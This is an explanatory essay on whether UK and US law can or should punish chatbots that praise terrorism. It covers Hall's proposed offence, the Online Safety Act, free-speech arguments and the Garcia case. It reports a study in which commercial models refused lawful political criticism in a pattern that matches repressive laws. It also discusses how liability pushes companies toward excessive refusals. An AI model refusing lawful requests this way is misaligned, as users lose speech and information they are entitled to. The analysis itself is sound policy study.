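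Hall finds several obstacles to using the Act more widely. It generally covers only the person in direct contact with the end-user. Someone further back is liable only if he arranged for that person to give the help, so the Act would not normally cover someone who trains a model that a stranger later hosts. The prosecutor must also show that the defendant had in mind the narrow class of propaganda that is criminal. Oddly, Parliament excluded the offences of encouraging terrorism and circulating terrorist publications from section 45 but left in the offences of supporting a proscribed organisation. Someone who supplies a model believing that the recipient will use it to encourage terrorism is therefore not guilty under that section, but he could be if he believed the recipient would use it to invite support for Hamas.

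Hall would like Parliament to simplify the Act and reconsider these exclusions. But that would not help with the closed loop, where the end-user commits no offence and so nobody else can be guilty of assisting one. Hall accepts that this would apply even to a person who designed a chatbot specifically to radicalise lonely people.

According to Hall, a person who builds a chatbot to help others plan attacks already commits several serious offences. The strongest argument for a new law is that someone probably commits none by building a chatbot to persuade users, over months of private conversation, that past attacks were glorious and that the group behind them deserves their loyalty. A prosecutor might argue that the builder was encouraging murder, which the 2007 Act also covers. But she would have to prove that he intended users to kill or believed they would, and a bot that only praises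 past attacks would be poor evidence of either.

Hall doubts that the company could be guilty for knowingly leaving the commander running. The criminal law sometimes requires a person to deal with a danger he has created, and Hall cites a case about a dropped cigarette that started a fire. But he knows of no case that applies this duty to someone who has supplied a means of producing speech, such as a word processor, and thinks it "highly doubtful" that creators of AI have such a duty. He also thinks people should rarely become terrorist offenders by failing to act.

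Hall does not think the law should reach everyone who contributes to a chatbot's output. He regards suppliers of computing power and developers of general-purpose models as too remote from any eventual harm, like a knife manufacturer. He sees a better case for prosecuting people who assemble special training data, build a model or character to generate terrorist content, or remove a model's restraints for that purpose. Even then, he worries about punishing people for what others might do after reading something. The man who murdered a worshipper near a mosque in Finsbury Park in 2017 had become obsessed with a BBC programme about grooming gangs, and nobody thinks the BBC should have been liable.

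### An offence of making the tool

Hall proposes punishing people who make or supply the chatbot, so that the prosecutor need not connect the maker with any user. The model is section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which Parliament added to deal with hacking tools. Under that section, it is an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply an article, intending someone to use it to commit certain computer crimes. It is also an offence to supply an article that one believes is likely to be so used, or to obtain one for one's own criminal use or to pass on. An "article" can be a program or data. A court convicted Lewys Martin under the section for possessing software that he could use in cyberattacks.

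Such an offence applies at a very early stage. A man who has written a hacking program and shown it to no one can be guilty, whereas the Serious Crime Act would require him to have done something capable of helping another person. Fraud law contains similar offences. The Criminal Justice Bill, which fell when the 2024 general election was called, would have added others, including one for templates used to print gun parts.

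The hard part is defining a terrorist chatbot. Hall considers three versions of the offence. The table shows how each would apply to the person who wrote the commander persona and to the developer of the general-purpose model that the character site uses. The last two columns give likely answers, because nobody has drafted the offence in full.

| Version | What the prosecutor would have to prove | The commander's author | The model's developer |
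|---|---|---|---|
| Intention alone | The maker intended the program to generate statements that encourage terrorism or support a proscribed organisation | Probably guilty, even if he meant the character as satire | Possibly guilty |
| Special design | The program's special purpose was to generate such statements, and the maker knew this and intended or believed that someone would use it that way | Guilty only if the prosecutor can show that he wanted more than a convincing character | Not guilty |
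| Hatred | The program's specific purpose was to stir up hatred on the grounds of race, religion or sexuality | Not guilty, unless the persona promotes hatred of such a group | Not guilty |

Hall rejects the first version as too broad. One reason is that it would apply to a satirist experimenting with a bot, because it covers what the bot generates regardless of the likely effect.

The other reason is that English law can treat a person as intending a result that they know is virtually certain. Suppose that one conversation in a million with a popular model produces a statement supporting a proscribed organisation, and that users hold ten million conversations. The chance that none of them produces such a statement is about 1 in 22,000. These figures are invented, but a large developer could face similar odds. The developer may do everything it reasonably can to prevent such statements and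 still know that some will occur. Under the first version, it might count as intending them.

The second version avoids this by making the offence depend on the program's purpose. Hall calls it more acceptable but foresees "immense difficulties" in proving that someone designed a bot to produce the narrow kinds of statement that terrorism law prohibits. The maker of a jihadist character could say he wanted it to boast, rant or shock, all of which it could do without encouraging terrorism in the legal sense.

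Hall also considered extending section 5 of the 2006 Act, which makes it an offence to prepare for an act of terrorism, to cover preparing to encourage terrorism. He rejected this because almost any conduct can count as preparation. For example, a man who sharpened a pencil intending to write an illegal placard with it would commit a terrorism offence.

### Why Hall would target hatred

Hall therefore prefers the third version. He thinks an offence covering programs designed to stir up hatred against Jews, Muslims, Black people or gay people would probably capture the basis of most terrorist propaganda. The prosecutor would not have to show that the program's maker had the elements of a terrorism offence in mind.

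This version would also avoid calling the maker a terrorist. Hall relies on the principle of fair labelling, which holds that the name of an offence should reflect what the offender did. A terrorism conviction can bring stricter rules on release from prison, extra conditions afterwards and continuing obligations to the police. Hall would generally reserve these for people whose risk needs special management. A teenager who builds an extremist character to amuse his friends may deserve punishment for spreading hatred without needing such supervision.

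This solution only partly fits the original problem. If the commander's organisation fought for territory or independence, he may never express hatred of any race, religion or sexuality. The offence might not cover a bot that admires the IRA's bombing campaign of the 1970s, but could cover one that insults Muslims and never mentions terrorism. Even a bot based on Islamic State, whose ideology is full of religious hatred, might talk mostly about devotion and sacrifice. The existing offences of stirring up religious hatred require threatening words, so if Parliament used the same test, a prosecution over a courteous commander would be difficult.

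The proposed offence is also described inconsistently. The annex discusses hatred on the grounds of race, religion or sexuality, and an offence of making or supplying the program. The formal recommendation at the end of Hall's report asks the government to consider legislating against the "creation or possession" of programs designed to stir up racial or religious hatred. Including possession could criminalise someone who keeps such a model on his own computer, but it might not affect someone who talks to the same model through a website, because Hall doubts that such a user possesses it.

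A more basic question is whether the offence would cover a character bot, since its creator may have written only a few sentences of description for somebody else's model. If Parliament copied the Computer Misuse Act, those sentences could count as data and therefore as an article. The recommendation uses the term "computer program", and it is less clear that the sentences would count as one.

### Whether to act before there are cases

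Hall's case for this offence is precautionary and does not rest on a claim that the problem is urgent. He writes that there is "little evidence" of a need for new laws on chatbot radicalisation, and that counter-terrorism law normally develops step by step in response to evidence. But the internet changed terrorism years before Parliament passed the Online Safety Act. It has also revealed many isolated people, including children, who might be especially vulnerable to a chatbot companion that is patient and always available.

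He thinks an offence could be useful even if prosecutors seldom brought charges, because it would signal to technology companies that they should not offer terrorist chatbots to the public. It could also close a gap in the duties of online services, because the Online Safety Act defines terrorism content by reference to terrorism offences.

Hall discusses the arguments against a new offence at length. Terrorists exploit AI as they exploit vans, and nobody thought vans required a new kind of terrorism offence. Many of the people who build or adapt models are overseas and hard to identify. If the police did find a terrorist bot farm in Britain, its operators would probably already be committing other terrorism offences. Fear of prosecution might also drive away researchers and investors. Hall borrows a test from David Goddard, a New Zealand judge, who suggests legislators imagine that a new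 law has failed and ask how it happened. An offence aimed at AI could fail because nobody can enforce it or because it damages a useful industry.

Limiting the offence to specially designed programs would reduce the danger to industry, since ordinary developers would have little to fear, but it would also limit what the offence could achieve. A design test would protect many of the experimenters and satirists whom Hall suspected of making the bots on Character.AI, and he specifically wants to protect satirists. The offence would apply most clearly to someone who builds a chatbot to radicalise its users, and Hall had not found such a person when he wrote his report.

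The argument that the law has a gap is much stronger than the argument for filling it now. The gap in the closed loop is real, and it covers recruitment as well as praise. Whether it matters depends on how likely purpose-built bots are to appear and how much influence they would have. A legislator could reasonably want the offence ready in advance, particularly if she thought such a bot would be cheap to build and hard to detect. But she should not expect the offence to remove many of the extremist characters people were making when Hall ran his experiment.

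### What the government has done

Shabana Mahmood, the Home Secretary, replied to Hall on 11 December 2025 in *Response to the 2023 annual report* (Mahmood, 2025). She recognised that terrorism legislation was difficult to apply in practice to people upstream, such as developers and data engineers. She said the Home Office was already considering how to legislate against these risks as part of wider plans for AI, and agreed to include Hall's recommendation in that work. She did not provide a draft offence or a date.

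Mahmood's letter also makes the existing law sound more complete than Hall found it. She noted his conclusion that terrorism legislation is generally sufficient where someone intends to use generative AI for terrorist purposes, but he reached that conclusion about help with attacks. On chatbot radicalisation, he found that existing terrorism legislation would "rarely if at all" allow the prosecution of a person who trained or distributed the bot.

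The government has been more willing to prohibit AI tools for making sexual images of children. In *Round 2*, a note of March 2026, Hall, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, observed that clause 65 of the Crime and Policing Bill, then before Parliament, dealt with possession of these image generators and no other tools. The government's proposed power to amend the Online Safety Act by regulation would not in itself outlaw tools for creating other illegal content, he added. But the power was so wide that ministers might be able to use it to create new offences, which Hall wanted Parliament to rule out.

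Clause 65 shows that legislators are willing to criminalise an AI tool before anyone has linked it to a particular victim or user, but the analogy with chatbots that praise terrorism is limited. It is already a crime in Britain to make or possess an indecent image of a child, even if nobody else sees it, so a tool designed to generate such images has an illegal purpose. Praise of a bombing may be lawful or criminal depending on the speaker, the audience and the occasion, and it is lawful in a closed loop between user and chatbot. Parliament would therefore be banning a tool whose output the user may lawfully read and, in many settings, repeat.

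Since then the government has focused on the companies. In December the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport opened a seven-week consultation on extending online safety law to more chatbots (*Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026).

The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's review of section 1 of the 2006 Act could have considered chatbots, but its terms of reference do not mention them or AI. The terms cover how prosecutors have used the offence since 2006, what evidence prosecutors need and why some arrests do not lead to charges. Changing section 1 would in any case do little about a chatbot praising terrorism to a single user unless Parliament extended the offence to private conversations and identified a person to hold responsible.

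Hall's term ended in November 2026 without a published report on section 1. In early December, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Welcome to the Independent Reviewer’s website* page still carried his request for views on the offence but no findings. He may have delivered a report privately. Hall (2026) writes in *The Terrorism Acts in 2024* that he normally gave his annual reports to the Home Office in draft, and that two of them appeared much later than he had expected. He also planned a final annual report on the digital side of terrorism, which might return to chatbots.

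It is not publicly known whether Rupert Jones has taken over the section 1 review. The Home Office did not mention the review when it announced his appointment, and in his statement Jones spoke only generally about scrutinising the legislation and making recommendations.

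## The case for leaving praise without incitement lawful

Hall treats the private conversation with the commander as a gap in terrorism law that Parliament might one day need to fill. Many civil-liberties lawyers would leave it open. They think the state may punish someone who urges violence or helps with an attack, but that people should be free to hear and judge opinions about past bombings, however repellent.

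The case for this view draws on international human-rights bodies, which were criticising glorification offences long before modern chatbots existed, and on American constitutional scholars and campaigners, who have argued more recently that governments may not freely control what chatbots generate. Neither group was thinking mainly of a chatbot that praises terrorists, so some of what follows applies their arguments to a case they did not discuss.

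### Vague offences and a contested label

In December 2008 four international experts on free expression issued a joint declaration on terrorism and speech. They included the UN's special rapporteur and the media-freedom representative of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. They said states should punish speech about terrorism only when it amounts to intentional incitement, meaning a direct call to terrorism that makes an attack more likely, or to actual participation in terrorism. They listed glorification among the "vague notions" that states should not criminalise.

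The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, criticised the offence in section 1 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2006 as too broad and vague, partly because a person could commit it without intending to encourage anyone. In its General Comment No. 34 (2011), the committee asked states to define offences of praising or glorifying terrorism clearly, but did not ask them to abolish those offences.

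Critics object that these offences are vague and, more fundamentally, that they are too broad. Vagueness leaves people unable to tell in advance what they may say. Under the British emulation test, whether praise is lawful depends on what strangers might infer from it. A company that runs a chatbot would have to judge this before the chatbot has written the sentence, and while knowing little about the reader. Parliament could make the law easier to apply by dropping the emulation test and punishing all praise, roughly as France does, but critics would like that even less because the offence would be broader.

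Breadth matters more because governments decide who counts as a terrorist and can change those decisions. Britain removed the Syrian group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham from its list of proscribed organisations in October 2025, after the group's leader had become president of Syria. Someone who praised the group in September risked prosecution for supporting a proscribed organisation, but by November the same words no longer carried that risk. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, raises a wider concern about government control in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. She warns that if chatbot output had no protection, a government could, for example, allow only output that recognises two genders.

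Some evidence suggests that chatbots can spread one government's restrictions to users elsewhere. Meta's Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body, put seven questions about political criticism to ten commercial models, including requests for critical pamphlets and limericks, according to Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026). For a user based in Australia, the models were much more likely to criticise the authorities in countries like Japan and the UK than in those that punish such criticism, like Thailand and Saudi Arabia. Anthropic's Claude wrote a pamphlet against King Charles III but declined to write one against the Thai king.

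The comparison between countries is useful because a general reluctance to criticise leaders would not explain the difference. But the test was small, with only seven questions in English, and they were about criticising governments, not terrorism. The board could not determine the cause, though it suggested biases in the training data or companies' caution about legal risk. The study therefore supports the claim that models already refuse some lawful political speech, in a pattern that matches repressive laws, but it cannot show that a penalty for praising terrorism would lead to more such refusals.

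### The reader's right to receive ideas

In July 2025, after an episode involving Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, a Polish deputy prime minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said that freedom of speech "belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence" (quoted in Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI-generated content and who (or what) is responsible*, 2025). Defenders of chatbot output can agree, because the right they care most about is that of the human who reads the reply.

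Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, consider people's interest in hearing ideas the strongest argument for First Amendment protection. They reason that free speech serves democratic self-government and the search for truth, and that both depend on people being able to hear ideas as well as express them. An idea can be valuable to a reader even if its source has no rights. For instance, the dead have no constitutional rights under American law, but the First Amendment still protects people's interest in reading Machiavelli.

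The Supreme Court has applied this reasoning to hostile propaganda. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it struck down a federal law that let the Postal Service withhold foreign communist literature until the addressee confirmed in writing that he wanted it. The Court based its decision on the addressee's rights, although the sender was a foreign government. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), a paper for the American think tank TechFreedom, adds *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which held that the state had no business telling a man in his own home what he might read. Barthold concedes that *Stanley* is partly about privacy in the home, but thinks this changes little because people should also have a right to use a chatbot in private at home.

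An adult in the United States may buy a real militant's memoir and read that an old bombing was heroic. Under this argument, if a chatbot playing the commander gives her the same sentence, the state needs a reason beyond dislike of the opinion to treat it differently.

A similar but weaker argument exists in international law. Aswad (2026), in *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers*, argues that the global standard on free expression protects people's right to seek and receive information of any kind, including generated text. But the Covenant lets governments restrict that right by law when necessary for aims such as national security. A government would have to justify a ban on the commander's praise, and it might succeed, since the Strasbourg court accepted that France could punish Rouillan for calling terrorists courageous and objected only to the severity of his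 sentence.

### Developers, writers and trainers

A second constitutional argument is that developers have First Amendment rights of their own. Barthold compares a developer to a newspaper editor, because it chooses the training data, the aims of the training and the limits on what the model will produce. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court decision about social media companies' control over the material they display. Volokh and colleagues are less sure, because a company's hiring and spending also influence what it says, and the First Amendment presumably does not protect all of those decisions. They call the question hard and would rather rely on users' rights.

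This argument is weak in the commander's case. Character.AI said that Hall's al-Adna bot did not reflect the platform it was trying to build, and a company can hardly call a sentence its editorial choice when it trained its model to avoid it. The argument would be stronger for a museum that commissioned a militant character for an exhibition. It also protects a company that blocks all praise of terrorism. Leaving such praise lawful would not require anyone to offer it.

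People who use chatbots to produce their own work have a stronger claim. Volokh and colleagues compare them to cameras and voice recorders, which the law protects because they help people to speak. A novelist might want a commander whose pride is frightening because it is sincere. A historian could use a chatbot to show students how bombers justified themselves, and a journalist could rehearse an interview. Someone who trains youth workers to talk to young extremists needs a character that argues back. A militant character who kept condemning himself would be of little use to any of them.

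One could object that a program has no convictions, so any extremist it plays is fake. John Stuart Mill valued hearing arguments from people who believed them, but Volokh and colleagues reply that this is no reason to deny protection to a devil's advocate, whether human or algorithmic. Another option is to exempt fiction and scholarship by law, as Australia's classification rules do for entertainment and satire. This would help a novelist who publishes a book, but it would help her less while she is questioning the commander, because the chatbot cannot verify who she is.

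Hall raises the underlying question himself. His report asks whether conventional free speech safeguards should apply to "the purely synthetic ramblings of bots". He accepts that generated content may have less intrinsic value than original human expression, but lists several ways in which it can serve human expression:

- It could help people with poor literacy or learning difficulties to communicate, especially with officials.
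- It may speed up creative work, such as composing music or publishing local news, or make new forms of expression possible.
- It offers new ways of obtaining information, for example through translation or by bringing scattered material together.

Hall's examples are good reasons to avoid a law that would make chatbots worse for everyone, but they do little to show that a sentence praising a bombing has value. To argue that it does, defenders of such output have to rely on its value to novelists, historians and curious readers.

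### Why companies would block too much

Even if praise of terrorism were worthless, a penalty for generating it could deprive the public of much other speech. The classic American case is *Smith v. California* (1959), about a Los Angeles bookseller convicted of possessing an obscene book. Although the Constitution did not protect the book, the Supreme Court struck down the city ordinance because a bookseller liable for the contents of every book would stock fewer of them, and his customers would lose access to lawful books too. Barthold argues that bans and vague duties on AI companies would have the same effect.

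Suppose a company expects to lose £1,000 whenever its chatbot generates an unlawful reply, and £1 in lost custom whenever it refuses a lawful request. It saves money by refusing any request where the chance of an unlawful reply is above about one in a thousand. Near that threshold, it would block roughly a thousand lawful replies for each unlawful one. The figures are invented, but a company will refuse too much whenever an unlawful reply costs it far more than a needless refusal. Users who are denied a lawful answer can rarely make the company pay for it.

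Barthold expects private lawsuits to make this worse. His example is a California law that requires chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. He thinks the referral requirement might survive constitutional review, but that the threat of lawsuits would lead companies to make referrals at odd moments. A company worried about being sued over terrorism might similarly refuse to answer a student's question about the IRA.

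This objection is strongest against strict liability for each reply, like the liability the bookseller faced. It is weaker if the company is liable only for unlawful output it knows about, and weaker still against Hall's proposed offence, which would apply only to programs designed to stir up hatred. OpenGlobalRights' *Regulation of generative AI must protect freedom of expression* nevertheless urges human-rights advocates to be wary of any new legal regime that limits permissible expression to combat the threats from generative AI, especially new criminal laws.

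### What the court decided in *Garcia*

The American arguments would all be weaker if a chatbot's words were not speech under the First Amendment. A federal court in Florida faced that question after Megan Garcia sued Google, Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI) and its two founders over her teenage son's suicide. She alleged that he had become addicted to conversations with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character, and that these conversations had led to his death.

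The defendants asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case before trial. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, Character Technologies argued that courts had consistently rejected claims against media companies over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly caused a minor's suicide. It also said that Garcia's demands would violate its users' right to receive speech. According to the order in Garcia (2025), a judge at this stage accepts the complaint's factual allegations as true and considers whether they make out a plausible claim.

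On 21 May 2025, Conway let most of the case go ahead, including claims that treated the app as a defective product. She found that the company could assert its users' First Amendment rights and that those users had a right to receive the chatbots' "speech", Free Speech Center reports. But she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". The company had compared its chatbots to video games and other media that the First Amendment protects. In a passage that Courthouse News quotes, Conway replied that her decision depended on how the chatbot was similar to those media, which the defendants had not explained.

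Conway left open whether chatbot output is speech, how much protection it would have if it were, and whether preventing harm to children could justify restricting it. The case did not involve terrorism. Some accounts go further than she did. The Tech Justice Law Project, which brought the case for Garcia, describes the ruling as meaning that the outputs "are not protected speech". That was the project's own argument, which Conway might have accepted later but had not yet accepted.

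Free-speech lawyers sharply criticized the ruling. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, finds it absurd to doubt that "words strung together" are speech and says the real question is whose speech they are. He partly blames the defendants. According to the order, they relied on their users' right to listen and did not claim to publish anything themselves. This may have helped them deny being publishers in other lawsuits, such as defamation claims, but it left the judge with no speaker to attribute the words to. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a campaign group, supported an immediate appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), since defendants in federal court have no automatic right to appeal at that stage.

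The case ended without an answer to the question. A court filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had reached an agreement with all the defendants (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). Nolan describes it as a settlement "in principle" that also covered other families' lawsuits (2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). In March, Lyons wrote that the first court to face the question had avoided it (2026, *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*). No later judgment appears to have resolved it.

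### Is the output anyone's speech?

The fullest argument against protection comes from the law professor Peter Salib. Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, looks for a person who communicates something when a chatbot replies, and finds nobody with First Amendment rights. He rules out the possible speakers one at a time:

1. The developer has built a system that can express almost anything, including opinions the developer would reject. Its output is no more the developer's speech than a child's words are a parent's.
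2. The user asks a question in order to get something new, so the answer is no more his speech than another person's answer would be.
3. The model has no constitutional rights.
4. A company has speech rights only to protect the rights of the people in it, so it cannot claim protection for words that are none of theirs.

Other scholars reach the same conclusion for different reasons. Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy, whose argument Lawfare summarises, rely on what they call speech certainty. As the Columbia Journalism Review explains it, something counts as speech only if the speaker knows what he said when he said it. Hall makes a similar point, that nobody knows a chatbot's exact words in advance, but uses it to doubt criminal liability, whereas Austin and Levy use theirs to deny protection. If both are right, the commander's praise is unprotected, yet nobody can be punished for it.

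Volokh and colleagues reply that developers design and refine their models to produce text that people will understand, so the output is unlike a pattern in the clouds. They add that a person who carefully shapes a model to express his own views may be using it to convey his ideas. Mwafulirwa (2026), in *A Free Speech Dilemma*, suggests that courts should examine the evidence linking the output to a human in each case, such as the source of the training data and the influence of the prompts. He thinks this link still exists for current chatbots.

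Salib does not deny that readers have an interest in the output, but he thinks the protection for listening alone is much weaker. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), American academics wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist whom the government had refused to admit. The speaker had no First Amendment rights, so only the listeners' rights were at stake. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal because the government had a legitimate reason. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers this a special rule for immigration. Salib answers with *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), in which the Court protected a foreign union organiser from deportation because he already lived in the United States and therefore had speech rights. He also cites *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), in which the Court allowed officials to stop journalists from interviewing particular prisoners face to face.

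*Lamont* is hard to reconcile with this, because the Court strongly protected people who wanted to read a foreign government's propaganda. It also seems the closest of these cases to the commander, because it concerned text that an adult wanted to read, while *Kleindienst* and *Pell* concerned who may enter the country and how officials run a prison. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) offers a more basic objection to the whole approach. It compares model output to a falling tree, which does not become a speaker because someone hears the crash. But a hearer cannot agree or disagree with a crash, as she can with a statement that a bombing was heroic.

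Even if the side favoring protection won this dispute, a law could still punish chatbot output whose content falls outside the First Amendment, as Lyons (2026) notes in a second article, *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*. Under *Brandenburg*, that includes incitement to imminent violence, but praise of an old bombing is far from incitement. Losing the dispute would not remove all protection either. Salib himself notes that where there is no identifiable speaker, courts have often allowed restrictions on particular viewpoints if they are not "narrowly partisan or political". A ban on praising only the armed groups that a government opposes could fail even that test.

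### The commander and the fifteen-year-old

The lack of a human author does not greatly weaken the case for leaving the commander persona's reply lawful when a historian asks it about the bombing. The developer did not want the praise, and the persona's author wrote only the character. But the historian's interest in reading the answer does not depend on who composed it. Neither does the novelist's, and the novelist may also turn the answer into her own speech.

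The lonely fifteen-year-old who already admires the group is a much harder case, but American law gives him more protection than one might expect. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, even though players take part in the violence. It held that the state has no general power to restrict the ideas that reach children. Barthold also quotes Judge Richard Posner, who argued in 2001 that minors need uncensored speech so that they can form political views before they first vote at eighteen. The Court did allow age checks for online pornography in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), but Barthold reads that decision as confined to material that is obscene for minors, and praise of a bombing is not obscene.

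Barthold is open to the idea that a state could forbid a chatbot from trying to persuade a minor to commit suicide. By the same reasoning, a state could presumably forbid a chatbot from urging a minor to carry out an attack, and perhaps from recruiting the minor, as in the joining variant. But Barthold doubts that a state could stop a chatbot from agreeing too much with a minor's opinions. The commander's praise is closer to agreement than to persuasion.

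Posner's argument is less convincing for chatbots because it assumes that a child who meets many opinions will learn to judge them. A bot that repeats a boy's own grievance back to him approvingly, every evening for months, does not expose him to more opinions. Goldman thinks the *Garcia* ruling was badly wrong, but he admits he is uncomfortable celebrating a listener's right to receive content when the listener was allegedly addicted to it and used it to harm himself.

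This discomfort does not justify a law that forbids the sentence to everyone, including historians and novelists. It also does not easily justify punishing the persona's author, who may never learn that the boy exists. It gives more support to a narrower rule about how companies let chatbots behave with children over time. Even that rule would probably need good evidence of harm in the United States, where a state could not keep the commander away from teenagers just because his opinions are vile. California lost in *Brown* partly because it could not show that violent games caused children to act aggressively.

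## The case for a legal duty on chatbot providers

A criminal court has to find a guilty person, which is difficult when a chatbot calls an old bombing heroic. Supporters of regulation would instead ask whether the company that offers the chatbot took reasonable steps to stop it generating such text. They treat endorsement of terrorism as a fault in a service, like faulty brakes in a car, so a regulator would not need to show that the company intended it.

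The provider can do more to fix the fault than anyone else. The person who wrote the commander persona can delete only that character, and a user can only close the window. The provider can retrain the model, filter its replies, remove the persona and look for similar ones across the whole site. A provider might also learn from a complaint that the commander is praising bombings and still leave it running. Hall doubts that this would be a crime, but a duty to assess and reduce risks could cover it. The penalty for neglecting that duty would be a fine for the company, rather than a terrorism conviction for someone who wrote a character as a joke.

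A legal duty can require a company to take proportionate steps without making it liable for every reply. In an invented example, a chatbot has ten million conversations a month, and 1,000 of them contain praise for terrorists. Better training and filtering cut that to ten. Liability for every reply would still cover those ten, and might lead the company to refuse many harmless history questions to avoid them. Under a duty to take proportionate steps, the company may already have done enough. This only partly answers the objection that liability makes companies block too much, because a regulator will notice bad replies more easily than needless refusals.

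On 18 March 2026 the House of Lords approved amendments that would have made it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026). The government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act.

### Which chatbots the Online Safety Act covers

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires online companies to assess and reduce the risk that people will come across illegal content on their services. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act, which the government is introducing in stages. Woodhouse (2026), in *The Online Safety Act*, expects it to be in full effect by mid-2027.

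Parliament wrote the *Online Safety Act 2023* mainly for social networks and search engines. Section 3 defines a user-to-user service as one where a user may come across content that another user has generated, uploaded or shared. A search service lets people search more than one website or database. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that a chatbot falls outside the Act if people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users, it does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot generate pornography.

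| Service | Does the Act apply now? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A social network where users post a chatbot's replies | Yes | Other users can see the posts |
| A chatbot that searches the live internet | Yes | It is a search service |
| A character site where users publish personas for others | Probably | One user's creation reaches other users |
| A companion app that talks only to its user and relies on its own model | No, unless it can generate pornography | It offers neither sharing nor search |
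| A model that someone runs on his own computer | No | He is not using an internet service |

The standalone chatbots that worry ministers are companion apps. Their users may face the same risks as users of a chatbot with a search function, but the companies that provide them have no duties under the Act. The results can be odd. Ofcom investigated the social network X over sexualised images created by the chatbot Grok. But in early February 2026, according to CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, Ofcom decided against investigating xAI, which provides Grok as a separate app.

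The commander's legal position differs from the companion app's because a user wrote the persona and published it for others. Ofcom said in an open letter in November 2024 that it considers sites offering user-made chatbots to be user-to-user services, and the text those bots generate to be user-generated content. The law would be less clear if the site had written the persona itself. Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* questions whether the output of a chatbot that the provider controls is regulated content at all, even on a service that the Act covers.

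Bringing every chatbot within the Act would therefore change little for the commander chatbot, because the site that hosts it probably has duties already. It is less clear whether those duties cover the chatbot's output.

### A duty that depends on a crime

The duties concern illegal content. Section 59 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* defines "terrorism content" as content that amounts to one of the terrorism offences listed in a schedule to the Act, which include encouraging terrorism and supporting a proscribed organisation. But in Hall's analysis of the closed loop, nobody commits those offences when a chatbot praises a bombing to one user in private. If he is right, the reply is not terrorism content and the provider has no duty to prevent it, even though the law was meant to avoid the search for an offender.

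The circle is tighter for some kinds of output than for others. Section 59 gives three ways for content to amount to an offence:

- using the words or images is an offence;
- possessing, viewing or accessing the content is an offence; or
- publishing or circulating the content is an offence.

Possessing an indecent image of a child is an offence, so it does not matter that a program made the image and showed it to one person. Possessing instructions that would be useful to a terrorist can also be an offence, which makes the planning variant fairly easy to bring within the Act. Possessing or reading praise of a bombing is not an offence, so a provider would have to rely on the first or third way, and both seem to require a person to express or publish the praise.

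Parliament foresaw part of this problem. Section 59 of the Act states that a bot's output can amount to an offence, and section 192 explains how a provider should judge whether it does. The provider uses the information reasonably available to it, taking account of its size and capacity. It must treat content as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer that every element of an offence is present, including the mental element, and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence would succeed. For a bot, the provider applies these tests to the conduct and state of mind of "a person who may be assumed to control" it, or of the actual controller if the provider knows who that is.

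This rule works best for a simple bot that posts messages somebody has written in advance. It is much less clear who controls the commander persona. Its author described the character months ago and may have forgotten it. The user's questions steer each reply, but he can hardly be held to have encouraged himself. The company could alter or remove the bot at any time, though it may have trained its model to avoid such replies.

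If the provider assumes that the author controls the chatbot and treats the reply as something he said to the user, the offence of encouraging terrorism still does not apply, because one user is not the public. Section 12(1A) of the Terrorism Act 2000 might apply, because a person can commit that offence in private. The provider would need grounds to infer every element of the offence, including that the author knew the praise might encourage this user to support the group. Those grounds are stronger if the user is a fifteen-year-old who has written that he admires the group than if the user is a historian asking factual questions.

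On this reading, the duty could cover some private endorsement after all. It would cover the joining variant more easily, since that bot openly invites support. But the reading relies on treating an absent author as the speaker, and Parliament may have intended section 192 only as a way of judging evidence about a real offence. This reading would also arbitrarily leave private praise for the Christchurch attacker outside the duty, because he belonged to no proscribed group.

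### What ministers could change

Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds a new section 216A to the Online Safety Act. The new section allows ministers to amend the Online Safety Act by regulation to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate the most serious listed offences. Ministers can apply the existing duties to any internet service that can generate AI content, create similar new duties, exempt some services, and give Ofcom powers to demand information and impose fines.

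Under the new section, AI-generated material no longer has to come from a user to count as "terrorism content", so Taylor Wessing's doubt about bots that the provider controls would matter less. The definition is otherwise unchanged, so the content must still amount to an offence. But the section also lets ministers amend any definition in the Online Safety Act, including the rule about bots in section 59, and decide what a defined term means for AI-generated content.

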